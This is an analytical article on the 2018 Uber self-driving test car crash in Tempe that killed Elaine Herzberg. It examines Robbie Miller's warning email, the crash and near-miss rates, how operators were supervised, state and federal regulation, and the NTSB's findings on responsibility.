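Kelley had a grievance against Uber, but Shoup's decision to suspend the route supports Kelley's account of the braking. The braking he described came after the email that supposedly removed the car's ability to brake hard. Either the change had not yet reached the software in his car, or braking within the new limits was still violent enough to make people ill. The second explanation is quite possible, since braking at 7 m/s² is far harder than a passenger would expect on an ordinary trip.

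At a staff meeting after the first article appeared, an employee asked whether there was any truth in it. According to the transcript in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Meyhofer called the article sensational. Khosrowshahi said it was not a true reflection of ATG, but also admitted that "we have screwed up". Neither mentioned the email or the brakes.

The engineers' stated reason deserves more weight than the suspicion. They gave it privately four months before the fatal crash, so it was not an excuse for the crash, and it fits what operators were reporting. Pressure for smooth rides probably made the decision easier to accept and may have discouraged anyone from reversing it. As Templeton noted, a smooth ride is a reasonable goal once the car is safe, but the quickest way to get one from immature software is to have the car brake for fewer things.

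The engineers worried about what would happen if the car braked unnecessarily and the operator was slow to take over, but they did not apply the same concern to a real emergency, in which a slow operator would leave nobody to brake. They sent their email in November 2017, within weeks of ATG's decision to have operators work alone in the car.

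## The manager's email of 13 March 2018 and the record of earlier crashes

On Tuesday 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller sent seven senior colleagues an 890-word email about the safety of the test cars. According to The Information, the recipients were ATG's head, Eric Meyhofer; its vice-president of software, Jon Thomason; and five other executives and lawyers. Other employees had objected to the change to solo operators, but Miller objected to how ATG ran the whole car programme, from its choice of operators to the time it took to investigate a near miss.

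The Information published the email on 10 December 2018, days after news broke that Uber had filed confidentially to go public, as SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) noted. According to Gizmodo, The Information's reporters corroborated Miller's assertions with 15 former and five current employees, so he probably did not invent the problems. His exact figures are less certain, because an operator could confirm that cars often came back damaged without knowing the fleet's collision rate.

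The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash* wrongly dated the email to February, perhaps because Miller used February's damage as an example. The mistake matters because Uber's executives had five days to respond before the fatal crash, not weeks.

### Who Miller was

Miller worked on the self-driving truck side of ATG, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. He had worked for Anthony Levandowski at Google's self-driving car project and at Otto, the truck start-up Uber bought in August 2016. By the time the email became public, he was at a new truck company that Levandowski led.

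His position gave him some reasons to be harsh. He was about to leave for another job and was comparing the car programme with his own side of the business, where he thought safety procedures were relatively good. There was also friction between the two sides. Morris wrote in March 2017 that former Otto employees were unhappy about spending less time on trucks.

On the other hand, Miller wrote before anyone had died, so hindsight could not have affected his account. He also sent his figures to the head of ATG and its head of software, who were best placed to check his collision rate against the company's records. Knowing that would have given him good reason not to exaggerate wildly.

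### Collisions and near misses

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. He said a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that ATG should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles".

These two figures are roughly consistent. A damaged car nearly every other day would mean about 14 in February. At one collision every 15,000 miles, 14 collisions would take 210,000 miles, or 52,500 a week. ATG was probably driving somewhat more. Its second million miles had taken 100 days, or 70,000 miles a week, and Wired's figure for late 2017 was 84,000. At those rates, 14 damaged cars in a month would be one every 20,000 to 24,000 miles. The difference is small for round numbers in an email, and some collisions may have left no damage.

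Miller also reported near misses as often as every 100 miles, according to The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018). At that rate, there would have been 2,100 near misses over the 210,000 miles driven in February, or 75 a day.

ATG's own figures from early 2017 show one critical intervention every 50 to 196 miles, and Miller's figure for near misses a year later falls within that range. If he was counting similar events, the cars were getting into serious trouble about as often per mile as before, while driving at least two and a half times as far each week. But he may have used a broader definition, since a near miss can happen without a takeover, for example if another driver gets out of the way.

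### Operators

Miller thought several operators had not been "properly vetted or trained". Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death* quotes another complaint, that ATG rarely dismissed operators for repeated poor driving.

According to the NTSB, ATG's hiring rules required operators to pass a criminal background check, an interview and a written test, and to have no more than three minor traffic violations in the previous three years. The standard for experience was low, since a 23-year-old needed only one year of driving.

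However, no one who started at ATG after May 2017, including Vasquez, had taken the pre-employment drug test that the company's own procedures required. This supports Miller's general complaint, although the NTSB found that neither Vasquez's driving experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash.

The two lower levels of the disciplinary policy also help to explain what Miller saw. Hitting a kerb was "negligence" and led to retraining. Speeding or running a red light was "serious", but a first offence might also lead only to retraining. The operator risked dismissal only after another infraction within 90 days, so someone who ran a red light every four months could apparently keep the job. Bad driving called for automatic dismissal only if it was so reckless that it caused an accident or near miss.

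### The three incidents

In one of the three incidents Miller described, a self-driving Volvo left the road and drove along the pavement for several metres. *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (Linder, 2018) placed the incident in Pittsburgh. Despite the headline, it probably happened at least a week before the crash, because Miller complained in his email of 13 March that ATG had "essentially ignored" it for days. He wrote that at Waymo, he would not have been surprised to see the whole fleet "immediately grounded for weeks or longer". He was guessing how a former employer would have responded, but driving on the pavement is a serious failure by any company's standards.

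In another incident, a driver in the next lane prevented a collision only by swerving away from the Uber car, according to MyJoyOnline. Miller also wrote about a near-crash in November 2017. He prepared a report on it and urged colleagues to investigate, but was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018). The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* reported that ATG did not investigate it until two weeks later.

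These last two accounts may describe the same event, since both concern a near miss with another vehicle. Smart Cities Dive lists a collision among the events that ATG was slow to investigate. This could be the third incident, or Smart Cities Dive may have mistaken the near-crash for a collision.

The reply that such incidents happened all the time was accurate if Miller's near-miss rate was right, but it was a poor reason not to investigate. Uber's software and operator had both failed to prevent a crash that the driver in the next lane then prevented, and ATG could not count on other drivers to do that every time.

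### What Miller proposed

Miller wanted two people in every car, one watching the road and the other monitoring the software and logging its mistakes. He wanted ATG to stop testing after any accident and to review every incident immediately, however minor. He also wanted everyone from developers to operators to be able to ground the fleet, and more staff to have access to the incident database. His most drastic suggestion was to take most of the cars off the road. "I suspect an 85% reduction in fleet size wouldn't slow development," he wrote.

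The smaller fleet would have made his other proposals workable. A car was damaged nearly every other day, so stopping after each accident would have meant stopping that often. At the same rate, a fleet 85% smaller would have damaged about two cars a month and had about 11 near misses a day instead of 75. If each near miss took half an hour to review, the work would have fallen from 37 hours a day to less than six.

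Cutting the fleet would also have allowed two operators in each car without any hiring. Tempe's 40 cars would have become six. Running six cars day and night with two people in each takes about 55 operators, and Tempe had 254.

It is less clear whether ATG could have removed so many cars from its fleet without slowing its engineers. Miller, who managed operations rather than software, only suspected that it could. He argued that the cars were already collecting "more than enough data", according to The Verge. ATG's habit of repeating the same routes supports him, since the 50,000th trip round the Mill Avenue loop probably added little. The usual argument for a large fleet, that it encounters more rare situations such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, holds only if someone finds those situations in the recordings. ATG was slow to review even the incidents its staff reported.

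Letting any employee ground the fleet would have caused some needless stops. If the cars really were collecting more data than ATG could use, those stops would have done the programme little harm.

### The 37 earlier crashes and incidents

ATG gave investigators its records of earlier crashes, and the NTSB found 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times along the side. IEEE Spectrum described most of the 37 as minor rear-end bumps. It also linked them to the 40 cars in Tempe, but the NTSB's total covers ATG's whole fleet.

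A test car hit something in only two cases. In one, it struck a bent bollard sticking out of a bicycle lane. In the other, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, and steered into a parked car. In the remaining two incidents, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped test car.

The best-known of these crashes is the rollover in Tempe on 24 March 2017, which happened after another driver failed to yield. Nobody was seriously hurt, and there was no passenger in the back seat, according to Morris. It was not a rear-end crash, so if the records are complete, it is presumably among the eight sideswipes. The NTSB's categories therefore don't show how severe a crash was, because one category could include both a scraped door and an overturned car.

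On the day of the rollover, the technology site Recode reported that at least 19 employees, including top engineers, had left ATG since Uber bought Otto. Some engineers who had come from Carnegie Mellon doubted that it was ethical to deploy systems Uber had not thoroughly tested. The rollover is weak evidence for their concern, since the other driver was apparently at fault. A more attentive operator or better software might still have anticipated the other car, but the published accounts do not give enough detail to tell.

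Responsibility for the 25 rear-end crashes is also unclear. The following driver is usually held responsible, but has little chance to avoid a crash if the car ahead brakes hard for a shadow or a tree branch. ATG's cars were known to brake unnecessarily, which may have partly caused some of these crashes. The NTSB did not publish the cause of each one.

### Why the two crash rates differ

By the time of the Tempe crash, ATG's fleet had driven about three million automated miles. It had passed two million in December 2017 and would have added between 650,000 and a million more by mid-March at the weekly mileages above. Thirty-seven events in three million miles is about one every 80,000 miles, a little under a fifth of the rate Miller gave.

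The gap is much wider if "hitting things" means only crashes in which the test car struck something. The records contain only two of these, or one every 1.5 million miles. At Miller's rate there would have been about 200.

A study of crash rates that Miller published in April 2019 allows a rough comparison with other cars. According to Streetsblog USA (2019), he calculated that companies' prototype cars had 4.3 crashes with injuries and 22.9 with property damage per million miles, compared with 2.5 and 17.7 for human drivers. The table adds the two rates together, on the assumption that he did not count any crash twice.

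| What was counted | Miles per event | Events per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| "Hitting things", in Miller's email | 15,000 | 67 |
| 14 damaged cars in February 2018, at 70,000 miles a week | 20,000 | 50 |
| Crashes of prototype cars, in Miller's 2019 study | 37,000 | 27 |
| Crashes of human drivers, in the same study | 50,000 | 20 |
| ATG's 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode | 80,000 | 12 |
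| The two in which ATG's car hit something | 1,500,000 | 0.7 |

ATG's cars crashed more than three times as often as ordinary drivers according to Miller's figures, but less often according to ATG's records. Both sets of figures came from inside the same company, so they almost certainly measured different things.

Manual driving is probably the main difference. The NTSB's total covers only automated mode, while Miller wrote about damage to cars and blamed operators as well as the technology. Vasquez, one of the operators, drove manually for 82 of her 234 hours at the wheel (35%). If that was typical, and if manual driving alone accounts for the rest of the gap, operators in February were hitting something every 6,000 to 10,000 manual miles, at least five times as often as the ordinary drivers in Miller's study.

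That would be a terrible record on the open road, but it is plausible if most of the damage came from kerbs, parking spaces and garages. Some evidence supports this. ATG's disciplinary policy used a kerb strike as its example of negligence, and after the crash the company gave operators extra training in parking and reversing, according to the NTSB.

The threshold for counting a crash can also make a large difference. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, estimated that police would have expected a report for only 22% of 736 crashes of self-driving cars on public roads. Counting every crash would give a rate more than four times as high as counting only reportable ones. The threshold can explain only part of the gap here, because ATG's records already included minor bumps and vandalism.

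ATG's records may also have been incomplete. The car that drove along the pavement in Pittsburgh, one of the most alarming failures in Miller's email, does not fit any of the NTSB's categories and is not among the 37 events. ATG may have left it out because the car hit nothing, which would be reasonable in a record of crashes. The NTSB gave no dates, so the collision in Pittsburgh a few days before Herzberg's death cannot be matched to a particular entry.

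February 2018 may have been an unusually bad month. More cars were on the road than a year earlier, and their operators now mostly worked alone. But chance could not plausibly explain 14 events in 210,000 miles, because at one event every 80,000 miles ATG would have expected only two or three. Without dates for the 37 events, nobody outside the company can tell how many happened that month.

Most likely, Miller counted every knock to a car, whoever was driving, and ATG's records covered a narrower set of events. His figure is better evidence of careless fleet management than of dangerous software. But if operators were damaging cars every other day while driving manually, that was still concerning, because the same people were supposed to take over when the software made a mistake.

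The records make the software look safe partly because operators prevented most of the crashes it would have caused. At one near miss every 100 miles, there were about 800 near misses for each recorded crash or incident. The near misses contained far more information about what the software got wrong, but ATG was slow to examine the ones Miller reported.

### The five days before the crash

Reports differ on whether anyone replied to Miller. The Drive wrote that executives reportedly ignored the email. Uber told Linder that a manager had replied, promising that the company would look into Miller's claims and saying it had a plan to review them. Gizmodo reconciled the two accounts, reporting that the executives Miller had addressed did not respond but that his own superior told him the team would review the issue.

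Miller left Uber on Friday 16 March, three days after he sent the email. Herzberg died that Sunday night. There is no public evidence that ATG changed its testing between the email and her death.

Uber later told Linder that the crash came shortly after the email and that it had included Miller's concerns in its safety review after the crash. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quoted Uber's public statement of December 2018, which was about returning to the road safely and neither confirmed nor disputed Miller's figures.

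Five days was too short for some changes that might have helped. Engineers could not have rewritten how the software predicted pedestrians' movements, and ATG took months to make Volvo's automatic emergency braking work alongside its own system. Executives could also reasonably have wanted to check the claims of a departing manager from another part of the division before cutting the fleet by 85%.

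ATG could have stopped testing within a day. It had suspended its Arizona tests by the day after the 2017 rollover, and it grounded the fleet immediately after Herzberg's death. Pausing to check the February damage reports would have meant losing a few days' mileage.

Putting two people back in each car would not have taken long either. ATG could have parked half the cars and paired up the operators who were already on shift. Many of them had worked in pairs until the previous autumn, so they knew both jobs. Managers could easily have announced the change at the briefing operators attended on every shift. Vasquez did not work from Wednesday to Friday of that week, but worked on Saturday evening and again on Sunday.

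It is harder to judge whether ATG could realistically have made such a decision. According to the NTSB, ATG had no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations both ran the tests and assessed their risks, so the same person was responsible for keeping the cars on the road and for deciding when they were too dangerous. An outside review after the crash recommended appointing a senior manager for operational safety and creating more ways for staff to give feedback.

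ATG's slowness over the preceding months is therefore a stronger reason to criticise the executives than their failure to act on the email within five days, which is a fairly weak one. Managers did not need Miller's email to know that cars kept coming back damaged in February, and he had already urged colleagues to investigate the near-crash in November. Managers had four months to improve how ATG handled such incidents.

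Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that Uber adopted many of Miller's recommendations when it resumed testing.

### Miller's later views on measuring safety

Miller was chief safety officer of Pronto, Levandowski's driver-assistance company for trucks. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, he became chief executive when Levandowski stepped down after being arrested on charges of stealing secrets from a previous employer.

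In 2019 he argued that companies were practising "safety theater". He said they chose convenient definitions to inflate their miles per disengagement, and like Koopman he thought the measure discouraged operators from taking over in unsafe situations. The Truth About Cars also reported his complaint that companies used voluntary safety reports to the federal government as publicity. The same article praised some of his criticisms but raised the question of how far they were a sales pitch for Pronto.

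The manager's study of crash rates was an attempt at a better measure than takeovers, because crashes are harder to exclude by definition and the comparison with human drivers gives the rate some context. But the gap between his email and ATG's records shows how much a crash rate depends on which crashes a company includes. His finding that test cars crashed about a third more often than human drivers is reliable only if he counted equally minor crashes for both.

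He told Streetsblog USA that it was "kind of crazy" to launch a self-driving car that could not beat an average driver even with a safety driver aboard. Over about 50 million miles without a safety driver, Waymo's cars have since been involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same places, according to IIHS. That result applies to a service Waymo considered ready to run driverless, not to prototypes like the ones Miller had warned about at Uber.

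## What regulators knew and could have required

Robbie Miller's email went to seven people, all at Uber, and no Arizona rule required them to pass it on. Some of the other warnings were public. News sites had published Uber's takeover rate in March 2017, a year before the crash, and while the tests were still running, an Uber spokesperson had said the company could put one person in each car. Arizona also had the power to stop the tests, which it used eight days after Herzberg's death. But no official was responsible for asking Uber how it kept its tests safe.

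### San Francisco, December 2016

Before the crash, California's regulators confronted Uber for starting its San Francisco trial without a permit. Uber argued that the rules did not apply to cars that still needed a person to monitor them. By that reasoning, the permit requirement would have covered almost nothing. According to the NTSB, California adopted its first testing rules in 2014 and did not add rules for cars with nobody inside until April 2018.

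Uber blamed human error when one of its cars ran a red light on the trial's first day. By the time the *New York Times* contradicted that claim, the fleet had been in Arizona for two months.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ended the trial within about a week by revoking the cars' registrations because Uber had no permit. A permit would not have required Uber to report the red light. Permit holders had to report crashes and, once a year, takeovers by the operator, but they did not have to report a car running a red light if it hit nothing and the operator did not intervene.

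The episode should still have worried Arizona officials. Uber had tested without permission, and its account of a dangerous mistake was in serious doubt. Because Arizona planned to rely on Uber's own judgement, it had good reason to ask for the company's records.

### Arizona's two orders

Governor Doug Ducey's order of August 2015 let companies test cars with or without a person inside, and they did not have to apply to Arizona's transportation department. As a result, Uber never had to describe its operators' training, its braking rules or its checks on phone use to anyone in the state government.

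Ducey's second order, of 1 March 2018, came 17 days before the crash. It required a company testing with nobody in the car to send the department a written statement within 60 days of starting tests. In it, the company had to confirm that its cars met federal standards or had an exemption, met the rules on registration, licensing and insurance, and could reach a safe state, for example by stopping, if the automated system failed. The department had no process for checking these claims.

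A company testing with a person in the car only had to obey existing laws. Uber's cars always carried an operator, so the company sent no statement.

The order therefore relied on the operator to keep the car safe, which is reasonable only if someone makes sure the operator is watching. Even the stricter rules for empty cars would probably not have exposed the problem on Mill Avenue, because they covered what the car would do when its system failed, and ATG's system was running normally when it misjudged Herzberg.

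### California and Pennsylvania

California required a permit for all testing. To test with an operator, a company had to train its operators, have them actively monitor the car, and test the car in controlled conditions before taking it onto public roads. The company could not charge passengers. The DMV reviewed each application and could ask for more documents. By January 2019 it had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator and one for testing without one.

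Pennsylvania, where ATG had its headquarters, had no testing guidance while Uber was driving there before the crash. Its transportation department had set up a task force in June 2016, but the guidance appeared only in July 2018. Task force members told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and how ATG ran its tests had significantly influenced the guidance.

A company applying to test in Pennsylvania had to confirm that it met 12 safety criteria and submit either a risk-reduction plan or the safety self-assessment that federal guidance recommends. The guidance covered operator training, fatigue and inattention. For tests above 25 mph, the company needed either a second operator in the front seat or enhanced training for a lone operator, with a training plan for the department to review.

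Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied. The department required more documents or explanations from each of them before granting a permit. All six used two operators, even though ATG had by then limited itself to 25 mph and so did not need a second.

### Federal guidance

The federal government regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, had none for automated driving systems. It did not require automatic emergency braking either, so ATG broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's system. Vasquez had a valid driving licence. ATG's test car therefore met federal and state requirements, although neither government had examined whether the car and its operator were safe together.

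In September 2016 NHTSA published guidance proposing that developers send it a safety self-assessment, and said it might later make this compulsory. A revised version in September 2017 listed 12 subjects to cover, including how a car detects and responds to objects, but the reports remained voluntary and did not need NHTSA's approval. The revision only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the operator would be "reasonable and appropriate".

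By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted reports, about a quarter of the number with California permits. ATG published its own in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash.

### Which warnings would have reached an official

The table compares the warnings with the main conditions the NTSB describes. Pennsylvania's column shows its July 2018 guidance, which came after Herzberg's death.

| Warning | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania | Federal self-assessment |
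|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent takeovers | No report | Yearly report | Safety measures for takeovers | Voluntary |
| One operator instead of two | No report | No rule on numbers | Second operator or enhanced training above 25 mph | Voluntary |
| Phone use and unchecked footage | No report | Training and active monitoring | Measures against inattention | Voluntary |
| Limits in prediction and braking | No report | Earlier tests in controlled conditions | Earlier simulated and closed-course tests | Voluntary |
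| Near misses and Miller's email | No report | No report | No report | Voluntary |
| Earlier crashes | No special report | Crash reports | No report listed | Voluntary |

Takeover reports like those California required would have come too late. Uber's first report to California was not due until January 2019. If Arizona had adopted the same rule and timetable when Uber began testing there, it would have received its first figures about ten months after Herzberg died. Officials could already have read the leaked figures in the news, and the number of takeovers was a poor guide to whether operators were paying attention.

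Regulators would have received crash reports sooner, but the reports might well have reassured them, because most of ATG's recorded crashes were minor and looked like other drivers' fault.

Requiring closed-course tests would not necessarily have revealed the software's limits. ATG already trained operators on a closed course with dummies that crossed outside a crosswalk, and it could have met such a requirement without testing how the software behaved when nobody took over. A self-assessment had a heading for detecting and responding to objects, but the company decided how much to put under it, and nothing required ATG to explain its rules for emergency braking.

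Regulators would have found it harder to uncover the problem with phone use. If asked how it prevented inattention, ATG could have given an impressive answer, since it banned phones, dismissed people for using them and had a camera facing every driver. But supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and an official would have had to ask how often they did. Pennsylvania sent every applicant back for more information, so its officials could plausibly have asked this, but it is far from certain that they would have.

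Pennsylvania's guidance would have addressed the switch to one operator more clearly than any other warning sign. Because ATG tested at up to 45 mph in Tempe, it would have had to put the second person back or submit a plan for enhanced training. The department could have refused the permit, but it could not have forced Uber to apply, and Uber had already tried to operate in San Francisco without a compulsory permit.

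No regulator required companies to report near misses or internal complaints. Miller could have written to the state, but Arizona had no office that reviewed safety plans for self-driving tests.

Pennsylvania's guidance would have had the best chance of preventing the death, because it addressed the operator's attention before testing started. But the state wrote it after the crash, and partly in response to it, so California's rules are a fairer guide to what a cautious regulator would have asked for in 2017. Those rules would probably have revealed little in time.

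### The case for light rules

Arizona's government presented self-driving cars as a source of jobs, research and safer roads. When Uber's fleet arrived from San Francisco, Governor Doug Ducey welcomed it and accused California of holding back innovation with bureaucracy and regulation. The strategy attracted companies and jobs.

The safety part of this argument deserves serious consideration. The NTSB's chairman told the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019) that road crashes killed 36,560 people in the United States in 2018, most of them in crashes linked to human error. If self-driving cars eventually prevent many such deaths, a rule that delays the cars will lead to more deaths.

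There was also little evidence that stricter rules worked. The NTSB found no comprehensive studies of how well state rules protected the public, and warned that the rules in California and Pennsylvania might not be the best approach. It acknowledged the criticism that California's takeover reports could make testing riskier.

Those are good reasons to choose rules carefully, but they do not justify asking companies for nothing. Requiring an application with a plan for keeping operators attentive need not delay development much, and the six companies in Pennsylvania applied voluntarily. California's permit requirement kept Uber out for a few months, but dozens of other companies still tested there. Arizona could have asked for a safety plan without copying California's takeover reports.

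After the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing but did not change the state's testing rules. In October 2018 he ordered the creation of an institute to research automated driving and help the state develop policy. The NTSB pointed out in late 2019 that any other developer could still test in Arizona exactly as ATG had. It also named the state transportation department's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash.

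### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

In letters sent on 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked three public bodies and associations to act and to reply within 90 days.

- It asked Arizona to require an application from every developer, including a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and to set up a group of experts to judge applications before granting permits.
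- It asked NHTSA to make safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them, including whether the developer adequately monitored its operators.
- It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, to tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the measures it had recommended to Arizona.

NHTSA declined in its reply of 6 March 2020, writing that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety (NHTSA, 2020). It considered voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to make companies more open and cars safer. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

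Its objection was reasonable for the software, since the NTSB itself had admitted that a standard test of what an automated car perceives would be difficult to develop. The objection was much weaker for operators, because an official can ask how many people are in the car or how often a supervisor checks the footage without understanding how the software works. SAE International, an engineering standards body, had already published guidelines for road-testing prototypes in March 2015 that covered the training and oversight of operators.

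NTSB board member Jennifer Homendy criticised the voluntary approach when the board discussed the crash. According to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, she said there was "a big difference" between "should" and "shall", and blamed the federal government and Arizona for failing to regulate.

Sumwalt made a related complaint to the Senate about driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA did not plan to check that carmakers restricted these systems to suitable roads, and intended to act if it found a pattern of defects. He called this reactive approach misguided. Such an approach would have done little to protect Herzberg, because regulators could see no clear pattern in ATG's crashes before she died.

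The NTSB did not accept NHTSA's reply. On 21 April 2026, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed both recommendations to NHTSA as "Open – Unacceptable Response". NHTSA also lists them as open. The NTSB marked its two recommendations to Arizona "Open – Await Response", which suggests that the state had given no substantive answer in more than six years.

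NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to the administrators' association as closed on 15 December 2020 but does not give the reason. This was the easiest of the three requests to meet, because the association only had to inform and encourage the states and could not make them change their rules.

### Crash reports since 2021

In 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. It used a long-standing power to demand reports or answers from companies, including makers of prototypes. The agency could therefore have asked ATG about its crashes, or how it supervised its operators, before Herzberg died.

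NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sets out the current crash-reporting requirements, as amended in 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if the automated driving system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if they caused property damage and met one of three further conditions: the damage probably exceeded $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car was the striking vehicle.

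If these rules had applied to ATG, it would probably have had to report the 2017 rollover within five days, because an overturned car usually needs towing. The collisions with a bollard and a parked car would have gone into monthly reports. Many of the minor rear-end bumps might have fallen below the $1,000 threshold.

The rules would not have covered most of what worried Miller, because they apply only to crashes. The car that drove along the pavement in Pittsburgh apparently hit nothing, and the November 2017 incident was a near-crash. Damage from manual driving would have counted only if the automated system had been on in the previous 30 seconds. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month, so any reportable minor crashes from February 2018 would have reached NHTSA by 15 March, three days before Herzberg's death. It is very unlikely that anyone would have acted on them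 in those three days.

NHTSA now expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated cars a year, so a few minor crashes from one test fleet would be easy to overlook. The public sees less than NHTSA does, because companies can claim confidentiality for their descriptions of how a crash happened. Consumer Reports objects to this in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Uber's explanation of the red light in San Francisco shows why it is useful for outsiders to be able to check such descriptions.

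The reporting scheme's legal footing is also not fully settled. NHTSA planned in 2025 to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. The agency also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the reports. It asked to extend that approval in March 2026, but in May it asked for reinstatement in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, apparently because the approval had lapsed in between.

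### Planned federal tests

NHTSA is now planning the kind of test it considered premature in 2020. A regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget lists a rulemaking that would start by asking for public comment on how to assess automated cars. NHTSA expects to identify the driving skills these cars need and to develop objective, repeatable tests of those skills.

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish safety requirements for autonomous cars before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The plan followed incidents in which Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses. NHTSA is also removing rules written for human drivers, and has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars designed to have no human driver.

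On 3 September 2026 the federal government promised the "first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in a national strategy, which the US Department of Transportation announced in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy creates no binding obligations. Congress could impose some, but *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) also lists maintaining the status quo and scaling back federal requirements among Congress's options.

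A test in which a dummy with a bicycle crossed a dark road would very probably have exposed the faults in ATG's software. But standards for finished cars do not solve the problem of testing prototypes, which developers expect to fail some tests. Until the software passes, the public's safety depends on the operator and on the company's supervision.

NHTSA's plans to update its guidance address that problem more directly. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency is seeking comment on subjects including safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks across a company. However, guidance is still voluntary. In April 2026 the NTSB noted that no federal rule required companies to manage safety risks when they test automated cars on public roads.

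## Who was held responsible and what Uber changed

ATG had broken no federal safety standard, so accident investigators and prosecutors had to decide who was responsible for Herzberg's death. The NTSB attributed it to the conduct of ATG, the operator, Herzberg and Arizona's government. Prosecutors, who unlike the NTSB could seek punishment, charged only the operator.

### What the NTSB decided

In its final report, adopted on 19 November 2019, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. ATG contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and having no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all three failings to an "inadequate safety culture". It listed two other contributing factors,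 Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

The NTSB does not assign fault or blame when it determines probable cause, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. In its probable cause statement, the NTSB said Vasquez was looking at her personal phone and not her work phone, which her lawyers later disputed.

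The NTSB said the level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood strongly indicated impairment. Investigators could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake, and said only that drug use was "possibly" the reason she crossed as she did. A company testing on city streets has to expect some pedestrians to be careless or impaired. After the crash, Tempe put rocks in place of the brick pattern that had looked like a footpath, and added signs so that people on the median could also see the ban on crossing.

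### What ATG lacked

The NTSB uses "safety culture" to mean the values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation handles risk. A safety management system turns these into formal procedures. The NTSB found fault with ATG on each of the four parts of such a system.

- Safety policy sets out methods and responsibilities. ATG had no overall safety plan.
- Safety risk management decides what protections a risk requires. ATG's cars had too few independent layers of protection.
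- Safety assurance checks whether the protections work. ATG had cameras in its cars but seldom reviewed the footage.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication. ATG put its phone and disciplinary rules in a larger booklet and did not have operators sign them individually.

ATG had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division. The head of operations, who was also the safety manager, had no experience in safety management. According to the NTSB's Operations factual report, ATG's guide to safety was Uber's list of eight company "norms". They include "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets", but none of the eight mentions safety.

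According to TechYes (2019), Uber accepted that it had no formal safety plan but replied that its policies, procedures and engineering practices together could be considered one. Uber had a point, because many of its rules were sensible, but ATG often failed to apply them. A formal plan would have made someone responsible for checking that it did.

The NTSB had evidence of a poor safety culture at ATG besides the crash itself, such as ATG's neglect of its own drug-testing policy, which was unrelated to the crash. If the crash had been the only evidence, blaming it on safety culture could have been circular.

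### Landsberg's statement

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, agreed with the report but added a statement. He objected to calling the event an accident, because accidents are unforeseeable and this was "a crash that was predictable and avoidable". He wrote that only the exact time and place could not have been predicted.

Landsberg accused both Vasquez and ATG's managers of complacency. He believed the managers removed the second operator because the car was performing as well as expected or better. That does not fit ATG's own explanation for the change, or how often its operators were still taking over from the car.

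He called the crash predictable for mostly general reasons: people are poor at monitoring automated systems, nearly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, and over 70% happen between intersections. He did criticise ATG for not watching its camera footage, but he didn't mention the takeover figures or Robbie Miller's email.

### Evidence missing from the findings

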